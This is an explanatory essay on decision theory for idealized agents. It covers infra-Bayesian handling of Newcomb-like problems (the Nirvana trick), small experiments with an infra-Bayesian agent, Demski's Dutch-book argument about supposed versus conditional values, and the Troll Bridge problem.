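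Kosoy points out that believing in a state of infinite bliss, odd as it may seem, is consistent with everything the agent will observe, since a good predictor's predictions never turn out false. But the list in step 1 must be complete. If it omitted the environment where the predictor foresees one box, taking one box would be worth N in every remaining environment, and the agent would take one box in pursuit of a reward that never comes. That choice happens to be a good one here, but elsewhere the same kind of omission could make the agent choose a terrible policy.

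### How high the payoff must be

In Newcomb's problem, a finite N is enough. Any N above 1,000 leads the agent to take one box, and an N of at least 1,000,000 also gives both policies their correct values. If N were below 1,000, both policies would be worth N, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

The condition is stricter when a false prediction may go unexposed. Let v be the value of a policy when the environment predicts it correctly. Suppose that under a false prediction, the agent departs from the prediction with probability δ and goes to Nirvana, and otherwise gets w on average. Murphy gains nothing from the false prediction if:

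δ × N + (1 − δ) × w ≥ v

If N is infinite, any positive δ is enough. This version covers the most decision problems, but it makes the mathematics awkward and requires deterministic policies. A policy that randomizes would sometimes contradict any definite prediction, so its value would be infinite in every environment. The agent can still decide to toss a coin if the coin is part of the environment, which may or may not include a predictor who can foresee the toss.

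The other version scales all rewards to between 0 and 1 and sets the reward in Nirvana to 1 at every step. This fits better with the theory of learning, but it covers fewer problems because a chance of Nirvana may be too small or too distant to make up for the reward lost under a false prediction. For example, suppose each step counts for 1% less than the one before. A correctly predicted agent gets 0.6 per step, and a mispredicted one gets 0.5 until it exposes the error. If the agent will certainly expose the error, Murphy avoids the false prediction only if Nirvana begins within about the first 160 steps. If the agent has only a 10% chance of ever exposing it, Murphy always prefers the false prediction, and the agent values its policy at less than 0.6.

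### A false prediction that the agent cannot expose

If δ is 0, even an infinite payoff does not help. δ is 0 for the two transparent boxes that Fiona faced if the predictor is infallible. Whether the second box holds the million depends on what the predictor thinks the agent would do on seeing it full. An agent could follow a "selective" policy of taking only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, or a "greedy" policy of always taking both.

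| | Environment foresees the selective policy | Environment foresees the greedy policy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective policy | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Greedy policy | N | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The selective agent would really get a million. But in the environment that foresees greed, the second box is empty, and the selective agent takes both boxes, just as the greedy one would. It never sees the full box, so it never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. The two policies tie at 1,000 dollars, and the agent may choose either. (The remaining two policies take only the empty box when they see it empty, and are worth 0 at worst.)

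This case violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call *pseudocausality*. As Kosoy explains it, what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. She regards this as a test of which problems are fair, since someone can always design a problem to defeat a particular kind of agent. But the transparent boxes do not seem unfair in that way, because they reward a policy that any agent could adopt. Calling the condition a matter of fairness is therefore more an admission that the theory has a limit than an explanation of that limit.

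The trick does work if the predictor instead considers what the agent would do on seeing the second box *empty*, and leaves it empty only if the agent would then take both. Suppose the agent would take only the empty box. If the predictor falsely predicts that it would take both, the agent finds the box empty and can prove the prediction wrong. Murphy therefore avoids that environment, so the agent finds the box full, takes both, and gets $1,001,000.

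A small chance of error also repairs the original case. Suppose the predictor fills or empties the second box by mistake 1% of the time. If she wrongly foresees greed, the selective agent still has a 1% chance of seeing a full box and exposing her:

correctly predicted: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010  
wrongly predicted: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × N = 990 + 0.01N

With an infinite N, Murphy avoids the false prediction and the agent chooses the selective policy. With an N of 2,000,000, the agent still correctly prefers the selective policy, worth 20,990 in the worst case, to the greedy policy, worth 11,000. But it would wrongly choose a certain 50,000 dollars over the selective policy. N would have to be almost 99 million for the agent to value the selective policy correctly.

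Kosoy and Appel also have a fix that does not require the predictor to make mistakes. They treat certain probability-zero events as possible, with a probability smaller than any positive number, and assign infinite value to even this chance of Nirvana.

### Where the payoff comes from

An obvious objection is that this is just EDT with false predictions ruled out. That is true for Newcomb's problem, where an agent that follows EDT and gives no probability to false predictions compares the same payoffs, 1,000,000 and 1,000. Another possible objection is that the infinite payoff looks like a device for getting a particular answer.

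The answer to the second complaint starts with hypotheses that describe a whole history, including the agent's actions, as joint AIXI's do. Such a hypothesis doesn't let the agent substitute a different action. To plan with it, the agent has to translate it into a rule that takes an action and returns the set of possible distributions over what follows. This is easy when the history contains the action. Otherwise, no continuation is consistent with the hypothesis, so the set is empty.

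The agent values each set by its minimum. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, whose minimum is infinity by the usual convention because every number is a lower bound for it, so the worst-case rule assigns a contradiction an infinite payoff. Kosoy told AXRP that she first introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc idea and only later noticed this derivation.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gets the same effect without an infinite number. The agent minimizes a loss between 0 and 1 instead of maximizing a payoff, and the probabilities in a hypothesis may add up to less than 1. The shortfall from 1 is the probability of a logical contradiction. It adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome.

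The derivation persuasively explains the payoff, but it assumes the worst-case rule. An agent that judged policies by their *best* case could assign a payoff of minus infinity to contradictions and would make the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it provides a guarantee that planning for the best case does not. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis that the agent can learn, the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees.

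Infra-Bayesianism also differs from the usual form of EDT in other problems. One of the post's examples has the same form as the message about the scandal, which led an agent that followed EDT to pay. Here the danger is a 1% chance of termites that would cost 1,000,000 dollars, and the blackmailer's letter asks for 1,000. The expected losses, with contradictions counted as no loss, are:

| | Environment foresees payment | Environment foresees refusal | Worst case |
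|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | 10,990 | 0 | 10,990 |
| Agent would refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay. If the environment predicts refusal, a letter arrives only if there are termites. An agent that would pay contradicts the prediction when the letter arrives, which earns it the best possible payoff, and it loses nothing when there are no termites, so its expected loss is 0. Murphy therefore chooses the correct prediction, under which the agent pays 1,000 dollars 99% of the time and still suffers termites as often as if it refused.

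In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, he gives it 10,000 dollars if he predicts it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars, and refusing has an expected value of zero. After heads, an agent following either EDT or CDT refuses, since paying would only lose it 100 dollars.

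The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because it does not discard the branches that its observations rule out. It keeps two extra numbers for each environment: the probability of what it has observed, and the value it would have received otherwise. After heads, the first number is 0.5. The second is 5,000 in the environment that foresees payment and 0 in the one that foresees refusal. Let a contradiction pay 10,000, the best outcome in the problem:

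| After heads | Environment foresees payment | Environment foresees refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 | 0.5 × 10,000 + 0 = 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Agent refuses | 0.5 × 10,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 | 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore still agrees with the plan it would have made before the toss. The finite payoff is barely high enough here to make Murphy choose the correct prediction, because the false one is worth 5,000 dollars to an agent that pays.

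These two cases show that infra-Bayesianism differs from EDT applied at the moment of action. But an evidential agent that chose its whole policy before the letter or the toss would also refuse the blackmailer and pay the mugger. In problems with a known predictor, most of the difference therefore comes from evaluating policies from the start. Infra-Bayesianism adds ways to update without abandoning that evaluation and to plan when parts of the world have no known probabilities.

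In all these examples, someone has already written the right hypothesis. To keep its regret low, an agent that has this hypothesis among its own and faces the problem repeatedly must learn to choose the best policy. The trick does not explain how an agent would get the hypothesis, or how it would know what a predictor does in response to each policy.

### Experiments with a small infra-Bayesian agent

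Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores only the extreme members of each set, because these are enough to find the minimum. Given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems.

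In another experiment, the agent chose between two arms of a slot machine. It knew only that arm 1 paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. At worst, this earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would, while always pulling arm 1 can earn 0.5 less.

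The comparison somewhat favors the infra-Bayesian agent. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one particular pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would also pull arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 gave higher rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct when an adversary may be controlling the rewards.

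The test most relevant to inconsistent hypotheses was a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knew the agent's probability p of taking one box, and with accuracy α foresaw one box with probability:

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The expected payoff is 10q + 1 − p, which rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below it. The agent chose the best policy in both ranges, taking one box with the more accurate predictors and both boxes with the less accurate ones.

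This provides little evidence about the Nirvana trick, because the agent did not need it. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a model that already depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no false predictions to exclude. Any agent that used the same model and chose the policy with the highest average payoff would have made the same choices.

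The last experiment did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm could also cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had probabilities for both. The results for agents that always took the action they rated highest were:

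| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent that knew how common risky worlds were, and far better than one that was badly wrong about it. With the wrong expectation, a Bayesian agent that explored by *Thompson sampling* (drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it) did almost as badly, with a median regret of 595.2.

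When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a high regret of 39.6, about what an agent would lose by pulling the worse arm a hundred times. The Bayesian agent had the right expectation in the safe worlds, so this row shows how much reward caution lost, but not how a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected danger would have done.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They have not yet extended it to multi-step decisions, where a false prediction might not be exposed for a long time and the size of the Nirvana payoff would matter most.

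## Must a supposed outcome match the outcome expected on learning of the action?

An agent can value an action by supposing that it takes the action, which gives the *supposed value*, or by asking what it would expect if it learned that it had taken the action, which gives the *conditional value*. The two values are the same by definition under EDT but can differ greatly under CDT. In Newcomb's problem, Carl supposes that taking one box would bring him $10,000 on average, but if he learned that he had taken one box, he would expect $990,000. Eve, who will take the $100 unless a cosmic ray strikes her, supposes that taking the $1 would bring her about $1. If she learned that she had taken the $1, she would infer that a ray had struck and expect to lose $999.

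Many people trust the conditional value in Carl's case, and nearly everyone trusts the supposed value in Eve's. Demski has argued that the two values should be equal, but also that simply using the conditional value is a serious mistake for an agent.

### The betting argument

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Demski constructs one against any agent that might take an action whose expected value differs depending on whether the agent supposes the action or learns of it.

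Suppose a predictor who is never wrong puts 10 dollars in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to leave closed. The agent can open only one box, and thinks it is equally likely to open either. This is Death in Damascus with money in place of survival. Under CDT, opening the left box has a supposed value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 dollars, because the choice does not affect what is already inside. Its conditional value is 0, because the predictor will have foreseen the choice.

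1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a betting slip for 2 dollars. If the agent opens the left box, the slip pays 5 − U dollars, where U is the amount in that box. If the agent opens the right box, the slip pays nothing.
2. The agent is not yet choosing a box, so it uses its ordinary probabilities. It will open the left box with probability 0.5, and U will then be 0. The slip is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.50 dollars, so the agent buys it.
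3. While the agent is choosing a box, the bookmaker offers to buy the slip back for 1 dollar. Selling is now part of the choice, so the agent uses supposed values. If it supposes that it opens the left box, it expects U to be 5 on average, so the slip is worth 5 − 5 = 0. If it supposes that it opens the right box, the slip is also worth 0.
4. The agent therefore sells the slip whichever box it opens. It has paid 2 dollars, received 1, and has nothing to show for it.

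In general, let S be an action's supposed value, C its conditional value and p its probability. If S is higher, the slip pays S − U when the agent takes the action, and if C is higher, it pays U − S. Beforehand the slip is worth

p × |S − C|

and during the choice it is worth 0. The bookmaker can sell it for slightly less than the first amount and buy it back for almost nothing. He can do this whenever p is positive and S and C differ, and he needs to know only S, C and p, which the agent knows too.

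The argument assumes that the agent bets by its ordinary probabilities before the choice and by its suppositions during it, and that the bets are too small to change what the agent does or anything else that matters. The requirement that p be positive is more restrictive. If Carl is certain that he will take both boxes, a slip on his taking one box is worth nothing to him, and his two values for taking both boxes are equal. Demski accepts that the argument then does not constrain what Carl supposes would happen if he took one box. He thinks that real agents are rarely so certain, and that a decision theory should also be good advice for people who are unsure whether they will follow it.

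### Objections to the bets

One might say that the agent has good reason to change its mind, because when it considers opening the left box, it knows that it is doing so. Demski answers that the agent makes no new observation between the two offers. Even if it did learn something, it would sell the slip whatever it learned, so it should not have bought the slip.

An agent that foresees the sale could also refuse to buy. An earlier version of the argument, Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, avoids this difficulty. A man fleeing Death can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. He supposes that his chance of survival is one half, so he values the bet at 1.50 and buys it. Once he has acted, he is sure that Death foresaw his choice, so he accepts 0.50 in return for paying 3 if he survives. He loses 0.50 overall. Foreseeing the second offer does not help him, because the bookmaker makes it whether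 or not he accepted the first.

Another objection concerns accidental actions. Suppose an agent that sometimes explores at random decides to sell the slip as part of the action it intends. When it explores, it may still hold the slip, which may then pay, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Demski replies that CDT is supposed to give advice about every action, and that it advises selling for each one. This makes the complaint about the advice rather than the agent, and the complaint is weaker because nobody needs to lose any money.

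Eve is in a similar position, because she takes the 1 only if a ray strikes. Her two values differ by 1,000 dollars, but the probability is one in a million, so the slip is worth only a tenth of a cent. When a reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* raised a cosmic-ray case, Demski suggested bets on which the agent would lose less than a millionth of a unit of utility. He also noted that a gap between the two values is easier to tolerate when the action is less probable.

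The bets also do not show which value is wrong, because the bookmaker profits from the gap between them and the agent could close it by changing either one. Demski takes his argument to show only that the two values should agree, not that EDT is right.

### Whether a sure loss counts against CDT

In a related argument, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*) describe a single choice in which an agent that follows CDT pays for something that loses money on average. They then extend it to a series of choices with a guaranteed loss.

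*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) is about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and "halfers" think 1/2. The paper gives a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT, adding to an older one against halfers. It argues that these thirders are vulnerable because CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision. The same explanation fits the two boxes, where the supposed value of 5 depends on the agent opening a box and finding 10 dollars in it.

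Some causal decision theorists accept such losses. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a game in which two people each decide whether to open a box. Each has already bought a side bet that looks favourable. With the side bet included, one player's average winnings in dollars are:

| | Other player opens | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Opens | −5 | 15 |
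| Does not open | −15 | 5 |

Opening is worth 10 dollars more whatever the other player does, so two people who follow CDT both open their boxes. Each then loses 5 dollars, regardless of how the game's coin toss lands. Schwarz still thinks CDT gives the right advice, much as others defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz discusses Ahmed's argument against this defence in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Defenders of taking both boxes appeal to the principle that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would have left her better off. Ahmed argues that the reasons for this principle apply equally to sequences of choices. Buying the slip and selling it back leaves the agent exactly 1 dollar worse off than refusing both offers and opening the same box, so the sequence violates the extended principle. A causal decision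 theorist can reject the extension because nobody makes a whole sequence of choices at once, but then needs to explain why the principle is compelling for one choice and not for two.

### Troll Bridge

The case against using conditional values comes from a problem by Sam Eisenstat, which Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10 and wading is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll destroys the bridge and the agent loses 10. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if the agent crosses and the axioms it reasons from, those of Peano arithmetic, are inconsistent.

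The agent looks for the highest payoff that it can prove:

```
U():   if A() = cross and the axioms are inconsistent, return -10
       if A() = cross and they are consistent, return 10
       otherwise return 0

A():   for u = 10, then 0, then -10:
           if the axioms prove (A()=cross → U()=u), return cross
           if the axioms prove (A()=wade → U()=u), return wade
       otherwise return wade
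```

This idealized agent can always tell whether a proof exists, and its design avoids the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. If it could prove that it would not cross, it could also prove "A()=cross → U()=10", because a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false, and it would then cross. The search therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it proves it will not take.

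Let P be the sentence "A()=cross → U()=−10".

1. Suppose that the axioms prove P, and that the agent crosses.
2. The axioms easily prove that wading pays 0. The agent would therefore cross only if they also proved that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. So the axioms prove two different payoffs for crossing. Together these prove that the agent does not cross.
4. Given that proof, the axioms also prove "A()=cross → U()=10", so the agent's first check succeeds and it crosses. The axioms can verify this check, so they prove that the agent crosses as well.
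5. The axioms are therefore inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and U() = −10.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if P is provable, then P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
7. By Löb's theorem, under which a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P, the axioms prove P.
8. The agent has now proved that crossing pays −10 and that wading pays 0. If the axioms are consistent, they prove nothing better about crossing, so the agent wades.

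Peano arithmetic is almost certainly consistent, so the agent could have crossed safely. Demski is troubled by the agent's certainty that the bridge would be destroyed if it crossed. The agent reasons as if its crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not blame it for wading, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own axioms consistent, and so cannot prove the bridge safe.

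### Adding probabilities and exploration

An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If r is its probability that the troll would destroy the bridge, crossing should be worth 10(1 − r) − 10r = 10 − 20r, which is positive when r is below one half.

Demski therefore has the agent assign probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes. The agent follows a chicken rule for probabilities, crossing if its probability of crossing is 0 and wading if its probability of wading is 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher conditional value, and wades if the values are equal. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

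1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves "if I cross, I get −10", and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of what its logic proves, so if crossing has a conditional value at all, that value is −10. This is less than the 0 for wading.
3. So the agent did not cross because crossing looked better. The only other reason its code allows is the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent does get −10.
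5. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves "if I cross, I get −10". The agent gives crossing a value of −10 and wades.

The calculation does not use the value of r. If losing the bridge meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, the agent would value crossing at minus a millionth and still give up the chance of gaining 10.

The chicken rule protected the agent in the five-and-ten problem, but here the troll makes the payoff depend on whether the agent crosses because of the rule. If there is a proof that crossing is bad, the agent could cross only because of the rule, which makes crossing bad.

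The same trick works against epsilon-exploration if the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. If the agent had a proof that crossing is bad, it would cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and the troll would destroy the bridge in both cases. Demski adds that an exploring agent that uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it found the proof and stopped crossing.

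He leaves out the proof of this last claim, and some readers doubted it. One pointed out that an agent with a limited search can prove only finitely many sentences, so the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Critch's version of the theorem for limited reasoners may fill the gap, but someone would have to show that its conditions hold for this agent. By contrast, an agent that learns by trial and error without using logic, and starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

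### Suppositions that ignore the proof

Demski's preferred solution, as of 2021, is to keep the two values equal in fact but let them differ within a hypothetical. For example, an agent might choose using supposed values of 10 for crossing and 0 for wading, which a proof about crossing would not automatically change.

In line 1 of the probabilistic argument, the agent imagines having a proof that crossing gives −10. Its conditional value for crossing would then be −10, but its supposed value would still be 10. It would cross because crossing looked better, so the troll would have no reason to destroy the bridge. Line 3 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer gives the proof. Without that proof, the agent's conditional value for crossing can also be 10, equal to its supposed value, so the bookmaker cannot profit either.

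A troll could instead punish any agent whose supposed and conditional values differ. Demski replies that agents who decide by EDT refuse to cross, and this troll would punish all other agents. Nobody could cross safely, so the problem would no longer reveal a mistake.

The solution is coherent, but in the example Demski simply chose supposed values that match the conditional ones. A general theory needs a reason for them to match, and he had not constructed one. One modest requirement is that the supposed outcome of the action actually taken must be the actual outcome. This is not enough, as he shows with a version of Newcomb's problem that has 1 dollar in the small box and 10 in the large one if a perfect predictor foresees one box. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and considers two hypotheses about the payoffs:

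| Hypothesis | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The contents do not depend on the choice | 5 | 6 |
| The contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

The agent takes one box and finds 10 dollars, which seems to favour the hypothesis that the contents match the choice. But if the contents do not depend on the choice, taking both boxes would have brought 11 dollars, and the agent never sees that outcome. In a market for supposed outcomes, a trader who bet that both boxes would have paid 1 dollar may therefore lose the money for good. Demski suspects that the mistaken hypothesis can survive this way indefinitely.

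### Changing the conditionals

The problem would disappear if the market cancelled every bet about an action the agent does not take. Only the bets on one box would count, and the trader who predicted 10 dollars would win money from the one who predicted 5. But with ordinary conditional bets, the Troll Bridge problem returns. If the agent proves "if I cross, I get −10" and crossing has positive probability, then the probability of getting −10 given that it crosses must be 1.

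Demski therefore considers treating conditional bets as basic, so that a proof of the material conditional does not fix their price. If crossing has repeatedly yielded 10, the price could reflect that experience. This blocks the argument at line 2, because the agent can have the proof and still value crossing at 10. But it requires giving up the rule that P(o | a) equals P(o and a)/P(a) whenever P(a) is above 0, which philosophers generally keep even when they treat conditional probabilities as basic. Demski calls this a radical step. He expects that the agent would still need the chicken rule but could now also cross for a good reason.

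An agent that never became fully certain of what it had proved might also keep a favourable view of crossing the bridge. Demski finds this unsatisfying because being stricter about logic normally protects an agent from losing bets, and only Troll Bridge seems to give a reason to be less strict. In Taylor's policy-dependent source code, the agent's program varies with its supposed choice, so the outcome depends on how one changes the program. Taylor accepts that a troll could reasonably punish some changes, such as adding a special exception to the code.

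### Accepting that the agent should not cross

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sound. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its axioms are consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross. Demski agreed that this was the argument and that its conclusion is not obviously crazy.

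He objects that an agent should work out what an action leads to before deciding whether the action would be a sign of madness. A chess player considering an odd move shouldn't assume that anyone who made it would play the rest of the game badly. The move might look insane only because she always avoids it, and its looking insane might be her only reason for avoiding it.

Refusing to cross seems reasonable for the agent that acts only on proofs, since it cannot take an unproved risk. The probabilistic agent's refusal is much harder to accept. It gives up 10 to avoid a possible loss of a millionth, and it would do so however low it estimated the risk. Abandoning the chicken rule would also stop the argument, but the spurious proofs would return unless the agent had some other protection against them.

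### Demski's changing position

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as a reason to let supposed values differ from conditional ones. According to Demski, he later accepted the betting argument and came to favour keeping the two close. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), by contrast, Demski treated the equality of the two values as a general answer to how counterfactuals work, partly because he knew of no better proposal. In a note added later, he withdrew his support for that direction, but not for most of the observations behind it.

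Demski's more recent work still uses conditional values. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would not want to modify itself. Their agents value an action by the expected utility given that their policy takes it. "My policy takes this action" is a sentence in the agent's own language, and it is neither a contradiction nor a certainty as long as the agent does not know the details of its policy.

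Demski and colleagues also cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so it need not prevent agents that reason this way from trusting their later selves. The difficulty in Troll Bridge remains because, although the agent there uses probabilities, it is certain of everything it can prove, and Löb's theorem applies to its proofs.
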